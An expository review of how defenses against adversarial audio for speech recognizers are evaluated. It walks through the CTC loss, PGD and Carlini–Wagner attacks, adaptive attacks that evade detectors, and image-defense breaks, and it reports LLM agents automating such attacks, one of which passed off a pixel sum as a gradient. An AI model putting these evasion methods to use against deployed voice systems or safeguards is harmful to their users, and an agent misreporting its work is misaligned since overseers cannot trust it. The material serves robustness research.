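# How defenses against adversarial audio are evaluated, and where the evaluations fail

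## Adversarial audio, speech defenses and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In an adversarial recording, a person might hear an ordinary sentence or a few bars of music, while a speech recognizer transcribes a command that nobody spoke. Voice assistants, call transcription and voice login all depend on models with this weakness, and researchers have proposed many defenses for them. Researchers who propose a defense usually evaluate it in the same paper by attacking their own defended system and reporting how often the attacks fail.

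*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that draws mostly on work with images, states that other researchers quickly show most defense papers to be incorrect. A figure like "95% robust" can be an honest measurement and still be wrong about how well the defense works. The reasons start with how a speech recognizer works and what an attacker does to it.

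### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. One second of speech is commonly stored as 16,000 samples, each a 16-bit integer. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes four steps that turn these numbers into text. Preprocessing picks out the parts that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. Feature extraction cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, usually of 20 milliseconds, and describes the frequency content of each. The classic method, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), takes the spectrum of a frame, rescales it roughly as the human ear does, applies a logarithm and keeps the most informative components of a cosine transform. A neural network then assigns each frame a probability for every character. Decoding turns these probabilities into a sentence.

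An image classifier outputs one label and has no counterpart to the decoding step. In DeepSpeech, the recognizer that many speech attacks target, the network produces 50 distributions per second over the letters, the space and a special "blank" symbol, written ε. A two-second clip therefore gives 100 distributions for a sentence of perhaps 20 characters, and nobody knows which frame belongs to which character. Connectionist Temporal Classification (CTC) gets around this. It treats any frame-by-frame string of symbols as an alignment, and reduces an alignment to text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so that "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". The probability of a text p is the sum over all alignments π that reduce to it, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

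$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x), p) = -\log \Pr(p \mid x)$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame i.

If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (ε) 0.6 in each of two frames, three alignments reduce to "a": "a a" (0.16), "a ε" (0.24) and "ε a" (0.24), for a total of 0.64. The empty text has only one alignment, "ε ε", at 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely alignment, "ε ε", and so outputs nothing. Beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of their alignments, can find "a". The same probabilities can therefore give different transcriptions, and an attack that works against one decoder may fail against the other. There are almost 10^40 alignments for 100 frames and 50 characters (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*),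 but dynamic programming computes their total probability efficiently. The loss is also differentiable, so an attacker can adjust the audio in the same way that training adjusts the weights, while keeping the weights fixed.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 speech recognizers as of March 2026. The most accurate now use transformer or language-model decoders, which generate each token based on the ones before it, and the best CTC model ranks 34th. CTC models remain common because they are fast, and developers still release both kinds side by side, as with *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages. The attacks below apply to either kind once the attacker swaps in the right loss, but they have been tested less evenly. Olivier and Raj (2022) complained in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* that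 most attack papers still tested the same one or few baseline models.

Researchers score a transcription by counting the edits that separate it from a reference. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "open the door" and the recognizer outputs "open a door", one of three words is wrong and the WER is 33%. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters. Changing "the" to "a" takes three edits and the reference has 13 characters with spaces, so the CER is 3/13, or 23%. Both rates can exceed 100% because a recognizer may insert any number of extra words. The leaderboard strips punctuation, capitals and filler words before counting edits, and some papers divide by the length of the longer string instead of the reference. If the reference is "door" and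 the output is "open the door", the nine inserted characters give a CER of 225% by the usual definition and 69% when divided by the length of the longer string.

### Two standard attacks

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the waveform x and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is sufficiently wrong, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is a text t that the attacker chose. For speech, targeted attacks are usually more threatening because, as Carlini and Wagner remarked in the paper described below, making a recognizer misspell a word is of little use.

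Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes a limit on the size of the perturbation and does as much damage as it can within the limit. With y as the correct transcription and L as the recognizer's loss, it tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

by repeating the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

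The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each sample raises the loss. The attack moves each sample by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack on image classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around a given image and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is some evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods will not do much better on the networks they studied.

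Speech papers often state the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the norm of the speech with the norm of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} \text{ dB}$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means quieter noise. The perturbation's norm is a tenth of the speech's at 20 dB and a hundredth at 40 dB. Olivier and Raj treat noise at 20 dB as not disturbing comprehension and noise at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate.

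The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem around: it insists on the target and looks for the quietest perturbation that achieves it. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, minimized

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x+\delta), t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where c sets how much the target counts against the size of δ, and dB_x(δ) is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech. Whenever the attack succeeds, it lowers the ceiling τ and continues, until it can find no solution. The authors ran it on DeepSpeech with 100 recordings and ten wrong target phrases for each, and counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly, without a single extra letter. Every one of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, at a mean loudness of −31 dB. (This figure compares peaks and has the opposite sign, so it does not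 convert directly into an SNR.) A refined loss, which stops pushing on a character once it is already the likeliest in its frame, brought the mean down to −38 dB. The price was that the results were now reliable only against greedy decoding. With beam search the output often moved towards the target without reaching it.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the psychoacoustic version of the attack, built for a recognizer without CTC. This version penalizes any part of the perturbation that rises above the masking threshold, the level below which louder nearby sound hides the perturbation.

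### Five families of defense

The simplest defenses, called input transformations, alter the audio before recognition to try to destroy the perturbation. They may round every sample to a coarser scale, lower the sampling rate or compress the file. They rely on the assumption that these changes will disrupt a finely tuned perturbation but leave the speech recognizable.

Detectors use the same fragility to reject adversarial audio rather than repair it. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021) transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and rejects it if the CER between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. Because the threshold is chosen separately, many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random benign one. If two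 adversarial clips score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign clips score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial clip scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to the input, typically several times, and combines the outputs so that no single precisely crafted perturbation determines the result. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applied the method to full transcriptions.

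Purification defenses use a generative model to reconstruct clean audio from the suspect input. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) describes AudioPure, which adds a little noise to mask the perturbation, then recovers the speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. AudioPure handles single spoken commands. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that a later system, WavePurifier, handles longer utterances.

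Adversarial training puts nothing in front of the recognizer. It changes the weights, by attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. For a voice-command classifier, it would mean running PGD on each clip of "stop" and training on the result with the label "stop". It costs much more than the other families, because every training step contains an attack.

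### What the attacker knows

Abdullah and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the pipeline they know: the task, the preprocessing, the features, the network and the decoder. A white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker some of them, a black-box attacker only the task (say, English transcription), and a no-box attacker nothing. Attacks can succeed with little knowledge. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, made a speech-command classifier output chosen labels in 87% of attempts without access to its weights or architecture. These names are not used consistently, though. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of image defenses, found that authors used the same term for different sets of assumptions.

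The scheme has no separate entry for the defense, so a paper can call an attack white-box when the attacker knows every weight of the recognizer but doesn't know that a purifier stands in front of it. The label is correct for the recognizer but not for the defense, which is what is being tested. In a test of a defense, a white-box attacker should know the model, its weights and the defense. The useful distinction is between a fixed attack, which is built against the undefended model and replayed unchanged on the defended one, and an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is fully specified and includes the defense in the attacker's objective.

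Carlini and colleagues argue for granting all of that. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public, since designs leak. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Fresh random noise can therefore be kept secret, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. A limit on how long the attacker can spend is harder to justify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not count a defense that takes ten seconds to attack as more robust than one that takes one second.

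### What a robustness claim says

Underneath the percentages, a robustness claim about a recording x has the form

$$\text{for every } \delta \in S: \quad f(x+\delta) \text{ has property } P.$$

Here f is the whole system with its defense, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those with an SNR of at least 30 dB. P is the property the output must have, which might be "the text is not the attacker's target" or "the WER stays below 50%". These properties give different claims, because a system can satisfy one and violate the other on the same recording. A perturbation louder than S allows may show that the defense is of little practical use, but only a perturbation in S can refute the claim.

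Robustness claims are hard to evaluate mainly because they cover every perturbation in S. A single perturbation that destroys P refutes the claim for that recording, however the attacker found it, while a thousand that leave P intact prove nothing about the rest. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares the task to proving a theorem, where a wrong proof is much easier to write than a right one. When an attack fails, either no such perturbation exists or the attack was too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases.

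Over a test set, the quantity of interest is robust accuracy: the share R of recordings for which the claim holds. No one can measure it directly. What an evaluation with attack A measures is R_A, the share of recordings on which A failed. Since A can only miss perturbations and never invent them,

$$R \le R_A \quad \text{for every attack } A.$$

A toy example shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose a defended command classifier is tested on 100 clips, and S contains exactly 1,000 perturbations per clip. For 95 of the clips, 50 of the perturbations fool the classifier; for the other five, none does. An evaluator who tries one random perturbation per clip has a 5% chance of success on each vulnerable clip, so they can expect to fool the classifier on about five clips and report a robust accuracy of about 95%. An evaluator who tries all 1,000 fools it on all 95 vulnerable clips and reports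 5%, which is the true value. The defense, the clips, S and P are the same in both reports, so the difference comes entirely from the attack.

An evaluator cannot try every perturbation. Even if an attacker may only raise a sample by one unit, lower it by one or leave it alone, one second of audio at 16,000 samples allows 3^16,000 perturbations, a number with more than 7,600 digits. Random testing is also inadequate. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Evaluators therefore use gradients or another guide to search for perturbations that fool the system, and a better search gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Combining several attacks tightens the bound further if the evaluator counts a recording as lost when any of them succeeds. If two attacks each fool 40 clips out of 100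 and share only ten, either alone suggests a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they show that it is at most 30%. When a paper reports WER under attack instead of accuracy, the measured error is a lower bound on the worst case. Guaranteeing that the worst case is no worse than a given level requires a proof that covers all of S.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true worst-case loss and its loss under that attack. This difference was large for image defenses. PixelDefend, a purification method, scored 75% under the original style of evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack, and a denoising defense fell from 75% to zero. Even evaluation with a well-regarded attack can overestimate robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free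 adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports bounds more than 22% below those from PGD on one adversarially trained digit classifier.

Undefended speech recognizers show the same effect. Olivier and Raj ran several attacks on seven models. The large Wav2Vec2 model appeared the most robust under a genetic attack, which mutates perturbations by trial and error without using gradients. At an average SNR of 20 dB, its WER rose only from 2.85% to 11.08%. The Carlini–Wagner attack then made that model output the attacker's chosen sentence for every test utterance, at 32 dB, with a perturbation about a quarter as large. Results also differed between gradient attacks. Transformers resisted PGD better than older recurrent networks did, but were more vulnerable to Carlini–Wagner. Testing with only one of these attacks would have produced the wrong ranking. The absence of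 a known attack is even weaker evidence of robustness. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), which presents new attacks on speech recognizers, notes that such an absence shows only that people understand the vulnerabilities poorly.

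## How image defenses were broken and the tests that came out of it

Researchers first documented how far reported robust accuracy can exceed true robust accuracy in image classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from three large re-evaluations published between 2017 and 2020. They relied heavily on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of ten kinds of object). Attacks are usually limited by how much they can change any one pixel, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the limit is typically 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 256.

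### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial images correctly had failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They began with a fixed attack, and six of the ten did much worse than previously believed. They then wrote an adaptive attack for each detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

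One of the ten was a second neural network, by Gong and colleagues, trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of the fixed attacks on MNIST. To fool the classifier and the detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged their scores into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for class } N+1 \end{cases}$$

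Here $Z_F(x)_i$ is the classifier's score for class i, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the highest classifier score is 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 15, so G predicts the extra class. A detector score of −0.5 gives it only 5, so G keeps the classifier's prediction. A standard targeted attack on G must therefore fool both networks to reach its target. The attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 10% larger than those needed against the undefended classifier.

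The exact form of G matters. An attack has to balance reaching the target against keeping the perturbation small. If the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no single weight balances the two throughout, and the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

### Three ways to lose the gradient, 2018

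A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against a white-box attacker, but without a proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* they found that seven relied on gradient obfuscation, which makes the gradient useless to the attacker without eliminating adversarial examples. They distinguished three causes of obfuscation.

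Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the string unchanged, so the derivative is zero, even though changing it to 0.71 flips a digit. The defense's inventors designed their own attack for these discrete inputs and measured 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and his co-authors kept the real encoding on the forward pass, used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient (the BPDA technique), and reduced accuracy to 0%.

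Stochastic gradients arise when a defense uses randomness. One defense resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and called a stronger attack over more patterns "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over fresh random draws (EOT) reduced accuracy to zero.

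Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000. PixelDefend, the purification method mentioned above, has this structure.

The new attacks broke six of the seven obfuscating defenses completely and the seventh partly. The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported figure. The standard form kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit on perturbation size, far below the accuracy originally reported for several of the broken defenses.

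### Thirteen defenses whose authors knew better, 2020

The share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had fixed the problem. They picked thirteen recent defenses, each illustrating a different idea, from three major conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. The table gives five examples on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.01 for ensemble diversity and 0.031 for the others.

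| Defense | How it works | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Each layer keeps only its largest activations | 50% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each predict one bit of a code for the class | 57% | under 5% | Removed operations that made the gradient numerically unstable |
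| Ensemble diversity | Several networks trained to disagree on the wrong classes | 48% | 0% | Took more and larger steps, restarted, added a different attack |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images and averages the results | about 57% | 43.9% | Put the blending inside the attack |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector per class | 30% | 11% | Aimed at one class at a time |

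One of the thirteen was Yang and colleagues' detector for speech recognition, which shows how an adaptive evaluation done in good faith can still go wrong. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcription. The two should nearly agree for ordinary speech, but they often differ for an adversarial recording because the attacker tuned the perturbation to produce the target phrase from the whole clip. The detector rejects the recording if the character error rate (CER) between them is too high.

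Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks. One used almost exactly the loss that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. It pushed the transcription of the whole clip towards the target text, pushed the transcription of the first part towards the beginning of that text, and kept the perturbation small. But the attack did not always succeed, even with no limit on the perturbation. That result cannot be right, because an attacker who may add any amount of noise can drown out the original recording. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem in the implementation, since the underlying speech attack is complicated and hard to debug, but they could not confirm this because they had no access to the attack code.

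They rewrote the attack. The hard part was choosing a target for the first part of the clip. If that part currently transcribes to six characters and the full target is "open the door", the attack pushes it towards "open t", the first six characters of the target. Pushing it towards the full clip's current transcription would conflict with pushing the full clip towards the target, because that transcription may be wrong until the attack finishes. The detector may also cut the clip at a random point, so the attack has to succeed with cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the clip. Each time it succeeds at all three, it lowers the limit on the perturbation and continues.

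The new attack reached the target phrase and passed the detector every time. The median largest change to any sample was 46 on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 values, about 1 dB more than the 41 for the undefended recognizer. The original evaluation had used the right kind of attack and nearly the right formula, but still led to the conclusion that the detector worked.

Asymmetrical adversarial training failed for a different reason, though Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected it to survive. In one version, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The attack in the defense's original evaluation raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 2. Raising both by 5 increases the attacker's loss from 2 to 7, but the system still picks the true class, now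 with more confidence. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because an attack can maximize it perfectly and still fail. Their replacement attack targeted each wrong class in turn and compared its score with the other classes' scores, which cut accuracy for this version from 55% to 37%.

A weak attack is more harmful when the defense includes adversarial training, because the model learns to resist only the examples the attack finds. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training alone. The k-winners-take-all defense in the table did far worse. In both cases, the added component made a working defense less robust, although the original evaluation showed an improvement.

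### Signs that an attack is failing

An evaluator cannot see the adversarial examples that an attack missed, but can often tell that something is wrong with the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several symptoms, and the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes them in a broader checklist. Most of the symptoms follow from the fact that an attacker can always ignore a larger perturbation limit, extra computing time or extra information, so none of these should ever make the best attack worse.

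Attack success should rise with the perturbation limit, since every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02. Without a limit it should reach 100%, because the attacker can replace the input altogether, for example by giving a speech detector a genuine recording of the target phrase. The error-correcting-codes defense failed this check in its own paper, which reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The paper had presented the drop in accuracy at larger limits as evidence that gradients were not the problem.

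Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks because they recompute the gradient after each small move and can correct their course, instead of making one large move from a single gradient. If the single-step attack does better, the iterative one has probably become stuck. Accuracy should also stop falling once the attack has run for enough steps. If it is still falling when the evaluator stops, the reported figure depends on the number of steps.

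Even after an attack has converged, restarting it or using a different attack may lower a defense's accuracy further. The ensemble-diversity defense was first reported to have 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size brought this down to 26%, 50 steps to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, where it stayed. Restarting the attack three times per image then gave 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, eventually reached 0%.

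White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since an attacker who knows the weights can still run any attack that does not need them. The reverse happened with adversarially trained thermometer encoding, which kept 80% accuracy against the white-box attack in its original evaluation but 67% against examples generated on another model. For the same reason, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, even with 100,000 or more samples.

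*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defenses against attackers who did not know the weights. The adaptive attacker queried the defended classifier for labels, trained a copy on those labels, and attacked the copy. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. But surviving such an attack is weak evidence that a defense works. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks through a copied model typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

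An adaptive attack should also clearly beat a fixed one. In the mixup paper, the two attacks gave nearly the same result on an adversarially trained model, so Tramèr and colleagues read the source code. They found that the "adaptive" attack averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had failed. Averaging the gradients at every step would have been better.

Finally, evaluators should count an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it. This lowers the measured accuracy below that of the best single attack only if the attacks fail on different inputs. The ensemble-diversity paper listed many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, and when one of those fails on an input, the others usually do too.

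### Planting an adversarial example

A defense can pass all of these checks and still have adversarial examples that nobody found. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and see whether the attack finds it. For an image x the test goes roughly as follows:

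1. Take the perturbation limit from the robustness claim. Draw many random points around x that lie inside the limit, and one or more points on its edge.
2. Remove the last layer of the defended network and freeze everything before it, including the defense.
3. Train a simple two-way classifier on the frozen network's features. It must label x and the inner points "inside" and the outer points "edge".
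4. Confirm that it labels them correctly. Each edge point is now an adversarial example for x, because it lies within the limit and gets a different label.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from x, and record whether it finds any point labeled "edge". Repeat for many images.

Only the last layer has changed, so a defense that obstructs the gradient should obstruct it here as well. But this time the evaluator cannot attribute a failed attack to the network's robustness. The evaluator should also check that random guessing rarely succeeds, because otherwise even a poor attack would pass.

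Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses. For eleven of them, the original evaluation failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, since an attack may find the planted example and still miss others. For a speech recognizer, the two-way classifier would also replace the step that turns frames into text, so passing would be little evidence that an attack can handle decoding.

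### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can evaluate a defense comprehensively. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied and had only partly broken two that they broke completely.

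Language models that write and run code have since made it possible to test this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of image defenses from research code and another 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. An automated agent receives a defense and must produce adversarial images that bring accuracy below half its normal value. The agent first runs the defense, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally iterates.

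Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the research code in that first round. With it, the agent got 31 of the 51 defenses running, made 22 differentiable, found adversarial examples with a single step for 13, and completed the attack on 11, or 21%. Many of the failures involved problems already known in 2018. The agent often could not find a differentiable substitute for a processing step, and in one case it supplied the sum of the pixels as a "gradient". When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never found the right fix. Some failures came from outdated software, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

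The scores rose quickly. When Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses by itself, and an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These results from 2025 models probably understate what current models can do. They may also overstate the agents' ability, because published attacks already existed for some of the defenses, although giving the agent the attack paper did not help much, and because the benchmark may run a defense with settings its authors would not have chosen.

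The results contradict the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated at all, but not the claim about comprehensive evaluation, since an agent's failure may only mean that the agent got stuck. Automated attacks have similar limits against language models, where attackers try to bypass safety training with text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that expert humans still routinely succeed after automated attacks have failed.

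*Claudini* (2026), which uses agents to invent new attack algorithms against language models, proposes agent-driven attacks as the minimum for evaluating a defense. That seems reasonable as long as researchers don't treat them as a full evaluation. In the first round of AutoAdvExBench, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a researcher can easily afford to run one before publishing.

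## Defenses tested only against attacks that ignore them

The easiest test of a new speech defense is a fixed attack, in which the evaluator replays existing adversarial recordings and counts how many still work. Usually very few do, often because of how the recordings were made rather than because the defense is strong.

### Why a minimal perturbation is fragile

Define the margin m as the log-probability of the attacker's text minus that of its strongest competitor. It is negative for clean speech, and the attack has to push it above zero. Because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the quietest perturbation that works, it ends with a margin barely above zero. If the gradient of m stays roughly constant, the perturbation needed to finish with a reserve r above zero has size

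$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{|m(x)| + r}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}.$$

Suppose an attack succeeds when the margin is above 0. The clean recording has a margin of −10, and each unit of perturbation raises it by 1, so an attack that stops at 10.1 units reaches a margin of 0.1. If a defense shifts the margin uniformly at random by up to 0.5 in either direction, the attack fails whenever the shift is below −0.1, which happens 40% of the time. If ten characters of the target each depend on a separate decision like this one, the whole phrase survives only 0.6^10, or 0.6%, of the time. The defense looks nearly perfect against this attack, but an attacker who continues to 10.6 units reaches a margin of 0.6, and no shift can undo any of the ten decisions. This requires about 5% more perturbation, an increase of 0.4 dB.

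Real defenses can hinder an attacker much more than that, and a fixed attack doesn't measure how much. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) rounded every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256. This cut the success rate of a genetic attack on a speech-command classifier from 84% to 2.1%. The attack could change each sample by at most 5. If sample values are spread evenly, that pushes no more than about one in fifty across a rounding boundary, so almost any coarse rounding would have passed this test.

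They then attacked a full speech recognizer, DeepSpeech, with perturbations made only of multiples of 256, which rounding leaves intact. This attack succeeded on 98% of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and on all of those from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. On LibriSpeech, the peak of the perturbation rose from −36 to −11 dB relative to the speech, or about 18 times the amplitude. This suggests that listeners would notice the added distortion, though Yang and colleagues describe it as something listeners can ignore. Surviving a simple moving average required an increase of only about 10 dB. Rounding therefore makes the attacker's job harder, but the fall from 84% to 2.1% doesn't measure how much harder.

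### Changing the arithmetic

The smallest change anyone could make to a recognizer is probably to round its internal arithmetic differently. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, built a defense on this. Neural networks can compute in several number formats: FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and split them differently between range and precision. Ordinary speech is usually indifferent to the choice. One CTC model had a WER of 2.04% on clean English recordings in FP32 and FP16, and 2.05% in BF16. (A recurrent model trained in FP16 was an exception, as its WER doubled in BF16.)

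Adversarial recordings are far more sensitive to numerical precision. Carlini–Wagner examples built for that CTC model in FP32 always produced the exact target sentence in FP32. With the same weights and audio, 28% of them failed to produce it in FP16, and 83% failed in BF16.

Pizarro and colleagues use this sensitivity in two ways. The recognizer can use a randomly chosen format for each recording, or it can run all three and compare the transcripts. The second method serves as a detector, which scores each recording by the average WER over the three pairs of transcripts. If two formats give "open the door" and the third gives "open the drawer", the pairs differ by 0%, 33% and 33%, for a score of 22%. The detector flags a recording if its score is unusually high for benign speech.

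Choosing a format at random stopped only 39% of the fixed attacks on the CTC model from producing their exact target, close to the average for the individual formats (0%, 28% and 83%). The attack still works whenever the recognizer picks the format the attacker used, and often when it picks FP16. Across all the attacks, including those that failed, the WER between the output and the attacker's sentence was only 11%, so most of the attacker's words appeared in the output.

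The adaptive attack adds up the loss in every format:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + c \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} L\big(f_p(x+\delta), t\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of formats and $f_p$ is the recognizer running in format p. With only three formats, the attacker can include them all and has no randomness left to worry about. Every adaptive example produced its exact target.

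Pizarro and colleagues ran this test on three German CTC models and four detectors. Besides PVP, these included *DistriBlock* (2023), an earlier detector from partly the same group, which measures how uncertain the recognizer is about each token, here by averaging the entropy of the token probabilities. A 50% to 50% split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split has 0.08 bits. An attack that stops as soon as its token is ahead leaves the top two nearly tied, which may be why entropy can detect it. The joint-score hybrid combines this entropy with the PVP score, and the multi-precision hybrid uses the entropy in all three formats.

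The table gives the range over the three models. Segmental SNR, a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short frames, was 19 to 20 dB for the fixed attack.

| Detector | AUROC, fixed attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack | Noise added compared with fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB | 1 to 2 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB | 4 to 5 dB |
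| Joint-score hybrid | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB | 10 to 12 dB |
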